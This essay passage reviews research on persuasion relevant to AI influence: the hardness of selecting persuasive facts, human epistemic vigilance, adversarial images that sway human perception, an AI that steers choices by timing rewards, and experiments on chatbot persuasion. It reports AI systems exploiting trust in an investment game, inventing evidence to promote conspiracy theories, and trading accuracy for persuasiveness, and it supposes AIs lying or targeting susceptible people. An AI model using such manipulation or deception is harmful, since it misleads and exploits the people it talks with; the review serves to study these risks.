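All these models assume that the persuader finds the best message without effort. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studies how much computation this search takes. The persuader knows some facts, can report any selection of them, and must decide whether some selection would raise the listener's belief in a claim above a given threshold.

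With 20 facts there are about a million possible selections, and with 100 there are about 10<sup>30</sup>. Judging the facts one at a time doesn't work, because each can change what the others mean. For example, a murder suspect's purchase of a large knife last week looks damning until you learn that he had just started work as a chef.

Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, and that a fast method for finding answers would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Checking an answer here only confirms that a selection of facts would persuade the listener, and doesn't tell the listener whether the selection is fair.

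The printed proof has a gap. Wojtowicz tries to turn exact cover, a known hard problem, into a persuasion problem. The goal in exact cover is to choose groups so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group. But the proof treats groups with no item common to all of them as if no two overlapped. In the resulting persuasion problem, the persuader can simply report every fact.

The theorem is still true, because it can be proved using a different hard problem, set cover. In set cover, one must choose a few groups that together include every item. Suppose each fact rules out one group of innocent explanations but also one way the suspect could be guilty. The prosecutor then faces a set cover problem, because he must rule out all those innocent explanations with as few facts as possible.

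The theorem also assumes that the persuader can work out exactly how the listener would react to any selection, and that the listener never wonders what the persuader left out. It guarantees difficulty only in the worst cases. Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. For example, to convince someone that a town is hot, you report its hottest days.

If the only way to choose which facts to present were to try every selection, each extra fact would double the work, so a million times more computing power would let a persuader handle only about 20 more facts. This is the best theoretical support I know of for the premise that intelligence has limited returns in persuasion.

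But a persuader rarely needs the best selection, only one that is good enough. And when good arguments are hard to find, whoever can search the most has the advantage. If they were easy to find, listeners could work out both sides for themselves. Wojtowicz makes a similar point to explain why people can be persuaded even when all the facts are public.

Limiting the number of messages can make the search harder still. Dughmi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, a persuader with a fixed number of messages has no fast general method for finding a plan guaranteed to achieve even 1% of the best possible result. A narrow channel therefore hinders a clever persuader, though again only in the worst cases.

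In October 2026, AI systems refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than that. Such a method can still be too slow to use. For example, a running time of 2<sup>√n</sup> would also refute the hypothesis, but it comes to about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for 10,000 variables.

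The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect Wojtowicz's theorem, which doesn't depend on the hypothesis. But the refutation does weaken a remark in the same paper that the computation needed to find a persuasive message can grow exponentially with the number of facts. NP-completeness alone doesn't imply exponential growth, and the hypothesis was the usual reason for believing claims of that kind.

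None of this gives an AI persuader a practical shortcut. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, but Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Training language models to persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned the prosecutor's problem into a test for AI. One language model tried to persuade another of a claim taken from debate websites and similar collections. The listening model rated its position before and after the attempt, on a seven-point scale from strongly oppose to strongly support.

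The strongest persuader Cheng and You tested was DeepSeek-R1, which newer systems have since overtaken. Against a small model from Meta, it gained an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. They also trained an even smaller model by rewarding it whenever it persuaded its listener. Training raised its average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also improved against two listening models it had not trained on, so what it learned was not specific to one listener.

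These results show that developers can cheaply train language models to persuade, at least when the listener is another language model. They are much weaker evidence about persuading people. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 of the conversations, and the reviewers found the listener's changes of mind broadly reasonable, but a person in the listener's place might have responded differently. The results also depended heavily on the choice of listener. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points against Meta's model and 1.48 against one from the French company Mistral.

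The listeners also didn't behave much like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. A Bayesian listener's belief doesn't change on average, so a persuader can gain only from the way the listener rounds her belief to one of the seven positions. If those positions are evenly spaced, the persuader can gain at most one point. Gains of 1.27 and 1.48 are too large for this model, unless the listeners' starting beliefs were wrong in a consistent direction.

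### How far the models fit a real conversation

The prosecutor has to report whatever his investigation finds, but a chatbot has no such obligation. Being free to lie doesn't give it any more power over a Bayesian listener, who gives less weight to the words of someone who might be lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other arrangement for communicating, including one in which the persuader can lie, would gain the persuader more than the prosecutor's does.

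A more serious omission is the persuader's ability to change what the listener stands to gain or lose. In Le Treust and Tomala's example, investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they must be 7/8 sure that a project is good before they approve it. If the firm raised the gain to 7, they would need to be only half sure and would approve everything. Bribes work in the same way, as do threats, which make refusing worse. An AI companion could also do this if the person came to fear losing its affection.

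The models also assume that the persuader knows the listener's prior and threshold. A real persuader has to learn them, which may take most of a conversation with a stranger.

The prosecutor model fits best where rules force honest reporting, as when a drug company must register a trial before running it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model is closer to a conversation with a chatbot, since people often ask chatbots to interpret facts they already have. How much protection either limit gives depends on how readily people accept a machine's explanation and how sure they need to be before acting on it.

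## Psychological experiments on how people filter what they are told

Psychologists have long disagreed about how easily people believe what they are told. The answer affects how far the bandwidth argument can rely on people's resistance to persuasion.

### Why listeners need a filter

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) proposes, on evolutionary grounds, that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. Listeners gain from communication when they learn something true and useful. Speakers gain when listeners think or act as the speaker wants, and sometimes a lie achieves that better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, liars would exploit them until listening did them more harm than good. But people still communicate constantly, so listeners must be choosing whom to trust well enough that both sides gain on average.

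People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd. We don't expect anyone to bump into us, but we casually watch where people are heading and pay more attention when someone moves erratically.

The argument applies to the speakers our ancestors met, who were about as clever as their listeners and often had to go on living near them. We can't infer from it how well the same filter would work against a far more capable speaker that doesn't have to live among its listeners.

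Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's seven authors, later argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. According to Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier thinks that believing we are gullible makes disinformation harder to fight. He also thinks that people err more often by rejecting good information, such as evidence that vaccines work, than by accepting bad information, and that most mass propaganda has failed.

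### What people check

Mercier (2021) stresses in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* that people tend to reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs. Young children do this too. In two experiments by Clément and colleagues, summarised on PhilArchive, most four-year-olds came to trust an informant who had been right before over one who had been wrong. But the children ignored even the reliable informant when they were told something that contradicted what they had seen for themselves.

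A listener following Bayes' rule would do something similar. Suppose an informant is right nine times out of ten about yes-or-no questions. If you thought a claim was 50% likely, hearing it from this informant should raise your estimate to 90%. If you thought it was 1% likely, hearing it should raise your estimate only to about 8%.

People also judge whether a source is competent and well-intentioned. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) found that three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one. Children did not grasp that what a known liar told them was false until they were about four, and they kept getting better at recognising deception until they were six.

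Arguments allow a speaker to persuade people who don't trust the speaker at all. In one puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Many people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married, but they can check the argument for "yes" without trusting the person who gives it.

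Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people arguments against their own answers to puzzles of this sort. Many switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but hardly anyone switched from right to wrong. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says dozens or even hundreds of experiments show people shifting their views in the expected direction when they hear a good argument, though often not by much.

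So the filter is meant to let good arguments through, and people will accept more of what an AI tells them if it finds better arguments than humans can. Logic puzzles are also unusually easy to check. An argument about immigration or drug safety rests on facts that the listener usually has to take on trust, and people talking to language models often fail to notice when those facts are wrong.

None of these checks is foolproof. Mercier once gave 20 euros to a respectable-looking stranger who claimed to be a doctor, to have lost his wallet and to need a taxi urgently. The stranger's business card was fake. The same story would presumably not have persuaded Mercier to hand over 20,000 euros. People have less reason to be careful when little is at stake, and a persuader who needs only small favours can take advantage of that.

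Mercier argues that shoppers who follow an advert when choosing between near-identical toothpastes are not gullible, since they lose nothing by it. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees, but points out that responding to such small cues also creates openings for manipulation.

### Evidence that people believe too easily

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people believe a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, with extra effort. In 1990 Gilbert and colleagues told people they would be learning words from the Hopi language and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Sometimes the experimenters distracted people while they were taking in that word. People later identified 55% of the false sentences correctly if they had not been distracted, but only 35% if they had, and distraction often led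 them to remember false sentences as true. It did not worsen their memory for true sentences.

If understanding and believing are the same act, an AI might get people to accept claims just by keeping them busy. But the participants in the experiment had no reason to care what a Monishna is. Sperber and colleagues point to a later version by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), which used statements that would be informative if false. Learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false, for example, suggests a good deal about Patrick. People did not automatically accept these statements.

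According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, by contrast, people assume others are honest unless something triggers suspicion. One reason to think so is that people are bad at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether speakers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing.

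Levine thinks this bias is sensible because most people are honest most of the time. If one statement in ten is a lie, someone who believes everything will be right 90% of the time, while someone who judges as well as these participants will be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%). But if half the statements are lies, someone who believes everything will be right only half the time. A habit that works well among mostly honest people could therefore work badly with an AI that lies whenever lying helps it.

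Sperber and colleagues reply that people could not know when to become suspicious unless they were already monitoring for trouble. They also suggest that listeners judge trustworthiness better from a speaker's competence and motives than from nervous behaviour. Many lie-detection experiments give participants little besides nervous behaviour to go on, so the 54% figure is less damaging to Sperber and colleagues' theory than it looks. A text-only AI also gains little from having no face, because faces so rarely give human liars away.

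Repetition can make a statement seem truer, which is harder to reconcile with a good filter. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the truth of plausible trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements did not rise in this way.

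Repeating a sentence that someone remembers perfectly gives them no new information in Shannon's sense, but it can still make them more confident that the sentence is true. Repetition is thus a small exception to any rule that ties influence to the number of bits delivered. The effect levels off quickly, since the second exposure added 0.4 points and the third only 0.1.

Knowing the right answer doesn't fully protect people either. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made people more likely to accept false statements even when they knew the right answer. For example, repetition made people more likely to accept that a Scotsman's pleated skirt is called a sari, even if they knew the word "kilt".

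Defenders of vigilance can fairly say that this too is trivia, which people let through because nobody will lose money by being wrong about a kilt. But many political opinions also barely affect the person who holds them. A voter who is wrong about another country's trade policy suffers no more than someone who is wrong about saris, though millions of such voters could change an election. The evidence for good filtering is strongest where mistakes hurt the listener, so it gives more reason to expect protection against a request to hand over one's savings than against a gradual change in what the public thinks.

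### Does the filter work on an AI?

People get plenty of evidence about an AI's competence but very little about its motives. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have seen it get hundreds of recipes, translations and spreadsheet formulas right. The four-year-olds in Clément's experiments trusted an informant who had been right before, and adults do the same. But a record of correct answers doesn't show whether the system, or the company that runs it, shares the user's goals.

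Reputation may also restrain a chatbot less than it restrains a person. Sperber and colleagues point out that people who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to stay honest, because a lie that helps them today may hurt them later. A chatbot that misleads someone in private may never have to deal with that person's friends, although its developer might.

An AI that can choose its own face and voice can control some of the cues people use to decide whether to trust it. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov (2006) in which people judged the trustworthiness of strangers from photographs. Judgements made after a tenth of a second closely matched those made with no time limit, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An AI could pick whichever face people trust most, whether or not such quick judgements are accurate.

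The simplest test is to tell people that a machine wrote the message. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the text, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The arguments shifted support by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people's support changed.

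People seem to like a message less when they think a machine wrote it. Karinshak and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred pro-vaccination messages without an AI label. But someone can dislike the source of an argument and still find the argument convincing, and Mercier's account predicts this when the argument is good. However, a label such as "expert AI" describes the source's competence rather than its motive. A fairer test of vigilance would be to tell readers that the AI's owner stands to profit if they change their minds.

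To study who changes their mind, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, assigned each of 770 people to one of four leading language models. Each person talked with the model in four separate sessions about a topic such as climate change, misinformation on social media or anxiety about maths, for a total of 3,080 conversations. After each conversation, participants reported how strongly they held their original position and how much they thought their opinion had changed.

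People tended to stick to their original convictions even after repeated conversations. Those who reported changing more tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. They also scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, so some of the people described as susceptible in the paper's title may have been paying attention to the arguments rather than being gullible. The models' reasoning was not especially good, though, since both the models and the humans used a fallacy in about one turn in six.

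The results don't justify the word "only" in the title. Personal traits and measures of engagement together accounted for 34% of the variation in how much people said their opinions had changed. That makes them useful predictors, but they leave about two-thirds of the variation unexplained and don't divide people into the persuadable and the immune. Reported change is also an imperfect measure, since people may not notice their opinions shifting.

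Some people are easier to persuade than others, which helps a persuader who can choose the audience. If traits such as trust in AI predict who will be persuaded, an AI could use them to choose whom to target.

### Images built to mislead

Adversarial examples pose a different kind of threat from the ordinary messages discussed so far. They are innocent-looking inputs that cause a neural network to give a wrong answer. For example, changing a photograph of a bear in a way people barely notice can make an image-recognition system label it a truck.

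Researchers can't design such images for a human brain directly, but an image that fools several networks at once will often fool another network that its designers never had access to. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether images of this kind also fool people. They designed images to fool ten networks, to which they had added a layer that blurred each picture towards its edges, much as the eye does. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each and asked, for example, whether each one was a cat or a dog.

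In one condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that a network would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the answer the researchers intended more often than chance. In another condition the right answer was available, and the altered images caused more mistakes than images with the same alteration added upside down. This comparison rules out the explanation that the alterations merely made the pictures messier.

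Showing an image for less than a tenth of a second gives people little chance to correct a first impression. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues therefore let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment they showed two nearly identical versions of a picture, such as one of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. The changes in one version pushed neural networks towards "cat", and those in the other pushed them towards something else.

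Even when no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the intended picture 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural network that the researchers had not used to design the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger changes influenced people more, but people still seldom mistook the omelette for a cat when asked directly what it showed.

Measured in information, 52% and 85.3% differ by a factor of more than 300. One choice by a person reveals about 0.001 bits about which picture the researchers wanted them to pick, while one choice by the network reveals about 0.4 bits.

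The images could also carry far more information than language. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. Shifting each one up or down by as much as 2 can encode more than 450,000 bits, over 50 times the 8,400 bits in a 14-minute text conversation. Yet the images moved people's choices by only two percentage points. Changes to text can't be hidden in the same way, because a reader can see every altered letter.

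Better models of human vision allow much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered images of animals using neural networks that were hard to fool because they had trained on altered pictures. They showed people each image for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. With the largest alterations in the main tests, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alterations were designed to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations designed with an ordinary network had no such effect.

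This is real control over what someone reports seeing, and it improved because the researchers had a network whose image processing was closer to human vision. But the alterations were much larger than the barely visible ones in Veerabadran's experiment, so part of the effect may come from adding recognisable features of the new animal, which people would report without any flaw in their vision. Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, made a similar complaint about some of Elsayed's images, which they thought looked halfway between two categories.

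Psychologists also disagree about how closely people's labels for such images match those of machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate how a machine will label an image designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour, and reports that agreement fell to near chance once experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers.

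*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes fitting a model to each viewer's answers and using it to tailor images that steered what that person reported seeing. For pictures of animals, fitting the model to a whole group improved its accuracy by about 4%, and fitting it to an individual added about 2%.

Guan and Valiant's own experiment comes closer to language. They used the McGurk effect, in which seeing someone's lips form one sound changes how people hear a different sound on the soundtrack. They chose 32 sentences from the novel *Little Women* that seemed vulnerable to the effect and paired the original audio with a video of the speaker mouthing slightly different words. Over a thousand people each watched a few clips. One heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates." Overall, participants misheard 32.8% of the sentences with altered video, compared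 with 13.4% with the original video.

So an AI with video might garble a message or occasionally change a word. It would have much less control over what people heard instead, since people misheard the same sentence in several different ways. Someone who mishears a sentence also still has to decide whether to believe it.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the Elsayed and Veerabadran experiments, takes them as a warning. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that an AI able to generate video, audio and text for one particular brain would be nearly irresistible, adding "I wouldn't stand a chance." The experiments show that flaws in machine vision can carry over to people. They give much less support to the idea that methods that affect whether people see a cat could also change what they believe, and Veerabadran and colleagues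 leave open whether altered images could make a politician look more trustworthy.

### Steering people with rewards

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides the best evidence that a very narrow channel can steer behaviour. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices from records of earlier players. They then had a second AI play many games against this simulated person, learning to push the simulated person's choices towards a target. After this training, the second AI played against real people without speaking to them.

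| Task | What the AI controlled | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | Which choices would earn a reward | 157 | 70% chose as the AI intended, against 50% with no preference |
| Press a key for one symbol and not another | The order of the symbols | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 in random order |
| Invest money with a partner | How much the partner repaid | 209 | The AI earned significantly more than when it aimed for a fair split |

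In the squares task, people chose the target square 70% of the time on average. A smiling or sad face showed whether a choice had earned a cent. The AI could not reward the target square every time, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

It got round this by timing the rewards. It rewarded the target square early on, until people came to favour that square. Then, when it predicted that someone would pick the target, it placed a reward on the other square, where the person would never see it. If someone picked the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

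Low bandwidth clearly did not prevent influence in this experiment. Each face carries at most one bit, so 100 rounds deliver at most 100 bits, which is ten seconds of human behaviour at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second. Observing a single choice gives about 0.12 bits of information about which square the AI favoured, roughly a hundred times as much as in the experiment with barely altered pictures.

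The AI did need an accurate model of the people it faced. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested an opponent trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of a model of people, it got only 58.1% of their simulated humans' choices. The AI also watched each choice before deciding on the next reward, so information flowed in both directions. This fits Touchette and Lloyd's result that a controller can gain from observing its target. In the task with symbols, by contrast, the AI got no information about the individual. It had learned from other people's mistakes how to arrange the sequence, and caused about 23% more errors.

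In the investment game, each person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send any amount to the AI. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the AI decided how much to give back. When the AI's goal was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to invest more. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When its goal was a fair outcome, it used the same methods to bring the two players' earnings closer together. Confidence tricksters also build trust before exploiting it, and a chatbot with a long record of good advice would be in a position to do the same.

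These results are far from showing that words can control people. In the squares task, both options had the same number of rewards to give, so people had no strong reason to prefer either. The AI also decided what they earned, which most speakers cannot do. In the investment game, people could have protected themselves completely by sending nothing.

A chatbot can also reward people, with praise, affection and attention, and it can time these rewards as carefully as Dezfouli's AI timed its smiling faces. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's approval might gradually do more of whatever earns it. But Dezfouli's AI had the exact value of each reward and received the result within seconds. A chatbot would have to estimate how much its praise means to someone, and it might take weeks to tell whether the praise had changed what they do.

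## Experiments on what makes language models persuasive

A language model is most persuasive when it makes many factual claims in a conversation, according to the largest experiment on AI persuasion so far. Hackenburg and colleagues ran it with 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. This matters for the bandwidth argument because a persuader who makes 25 claims in nine minutes uses much more of the available bandwidth than one who makes six.

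Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statements again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although people could have left after two turns and still collected their fee. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly varied which model people talked to, how it was trained, which strategy it used and what information it had about the person, to measure the effect of each separately.

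### Model size

In 2024 it looked as though making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested short messages written by 24 models on ten American political issues in a survey of 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) added about 2.9 points.

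Even that gain seemed to arise because small models sometimes wrote garbled or off-topic messages. Once the researchers took this into account, size made no significant difference. The biggest models of the time already wrote coherently and stayed on topic every time, so the researchers expected single messages to soon stop getting more persuasive.

The later experiment with conversations also found diminishing returns to size. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, raising a 10-point effect to 20 points through size alone would take nearly two million times as much computation. This fits the premise that greater intelligence brings limited returns in persuasion, though size is only a rough stand-in for intelligence.

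But the leading models showed no sign in these conversations of having reached a limit to their persuasiveness. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while an August 2024 version, probably about the same size, moved it by 8.6. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI had changed how it trained GPT-4o after the initial training on huge amounts of text, and this change increased persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computation would be expected to.

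### Training, instructions and personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

Choosing one of 12 drafts takes only about 3.6 bits, but it made the openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the choice mattered little. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain.

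The choice of strategy mattered about as much. When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as possible, it moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 when they told it to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before offering any arguments.

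When the researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also details such as age, education and party, this tailoring increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports a larger benefit in debates between people and GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a winner. Without those details, it had no reliable advantage over humans.

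These experiments measure only the benefit of giving a model information about someone before the conversation starts. A model without that information still learns the person's views as they talk, which may be most of what it needs to argue about a tax. None of the models had months of private conversations to draw on. Touchette and Lloyd's bound limits how much control a persuader can gain from each bit it learns about a person, but it doesn't determine whether a given bit, such as one about the person's age, is useful at all.

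### More claims and more errors

Across the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the versions tested.

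This doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims. A model assigned the strategy of giving evidence may also sound more expert or organise its arguments better.

The most persuasive models also tended to be the least accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones.

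The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. This is a very large effect for a nine-minute chat about politics. These models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, yet the listeners' filters evidently did not stop the persuasion.

### Conspiracy theories

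People who believe in conspiracy theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence, so they are a harder test of a model's persuasiveness. In experiments published in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another. The reduction had not faded two months later. In the British experiment, by contrast, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month.

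In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why this worked. Their first experiment included 1,290 believers, who were on average about 82% sure of their theory at the start.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told people the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
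| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a reliable difference, although the experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about 6 points. The AI's advantage in this setting seems to be that it knows the evidence about almost any theory people bring up. The researchers suggest that people could do about as well if they had the same evidence. Nothing in the results points to a hidden technique for bypassing someone's judgement.

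In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of those who chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

GPT-4o was about as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it, which suggests that persuasion depends on more than good evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions. People rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory.

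One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Such a large swing was unusual, but the corrections, which a real manipulator would not supply, also left participants on average less convinced than they had been at the start.

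Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because it sometimes argued against them. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that supported a false conclusion, like Wojtowicz's persuader. Three of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote them and lowered belief by 14 points.

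When the AI promoted a theory, people's beliefs changed much more than their stated willingness to post in its favour. Participants who talked with these newer models also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Conversations against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, but conversations promoting one did not significantly increase that share with any of the models. People seem to be more careful when their reputation is at stake, as Mercier's account of vigilance predicts.

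### Elections, quizzes and shopping

Voters choosing between famous candidates have usually heard most of the arguments already. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this moved preferences by a couple of points out of 100, which is a small effect but larger than that of a typical campaign advert.

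The AI had larger effects in Canada and Poland, where it moved voters who opposed its candidate by about 10 points. The largest shift came among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which few people have settled views on. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, arguments based on facts worked better than discussion of the candidates' personalities.

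*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion with a quiz that paid participants for correct answers, because people risk nothing when they only state a preference. The quiz had ten questions with two options each. On each question, a persuader tried to steer the participant towards the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader was either a person, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

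| Who advised the participant | Correct answers when steered right | Correct answers when steered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. From that baseline, Claude reduced the number of correct answers by about twice as much as a paid human did when both were trying to mislead. By this measure, Claude's persuasion was superhuman, but only modestly better than that of ordinary people.

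Participants also became more wary of Claude as the quiz went on. On the first question they followed its advice about 13 points more often than a human's, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Participants who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards. Catching a human persuader arguing for the wrong answer had no significant effect. A longer relationship can therefore help the listener as well as the AI, provided the listener sometimes knows enough to spot a bad argument.

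The biggest effect on behaviour comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then let 2,012 frequent readers choose one book to keep. 22% of people chose a sponsored book when they used an ordinary search page that ranked those books near the top, compared with 61% when an AI assistant tried to persuade them to choose one.

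The researchers also told one group that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 56% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning. Unlike Gallegos's labels, this warning disclosed the speaker's motive, so the experiment comes close to testing vigilance. A political motive may put people off more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot correcting economic misconceptions was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

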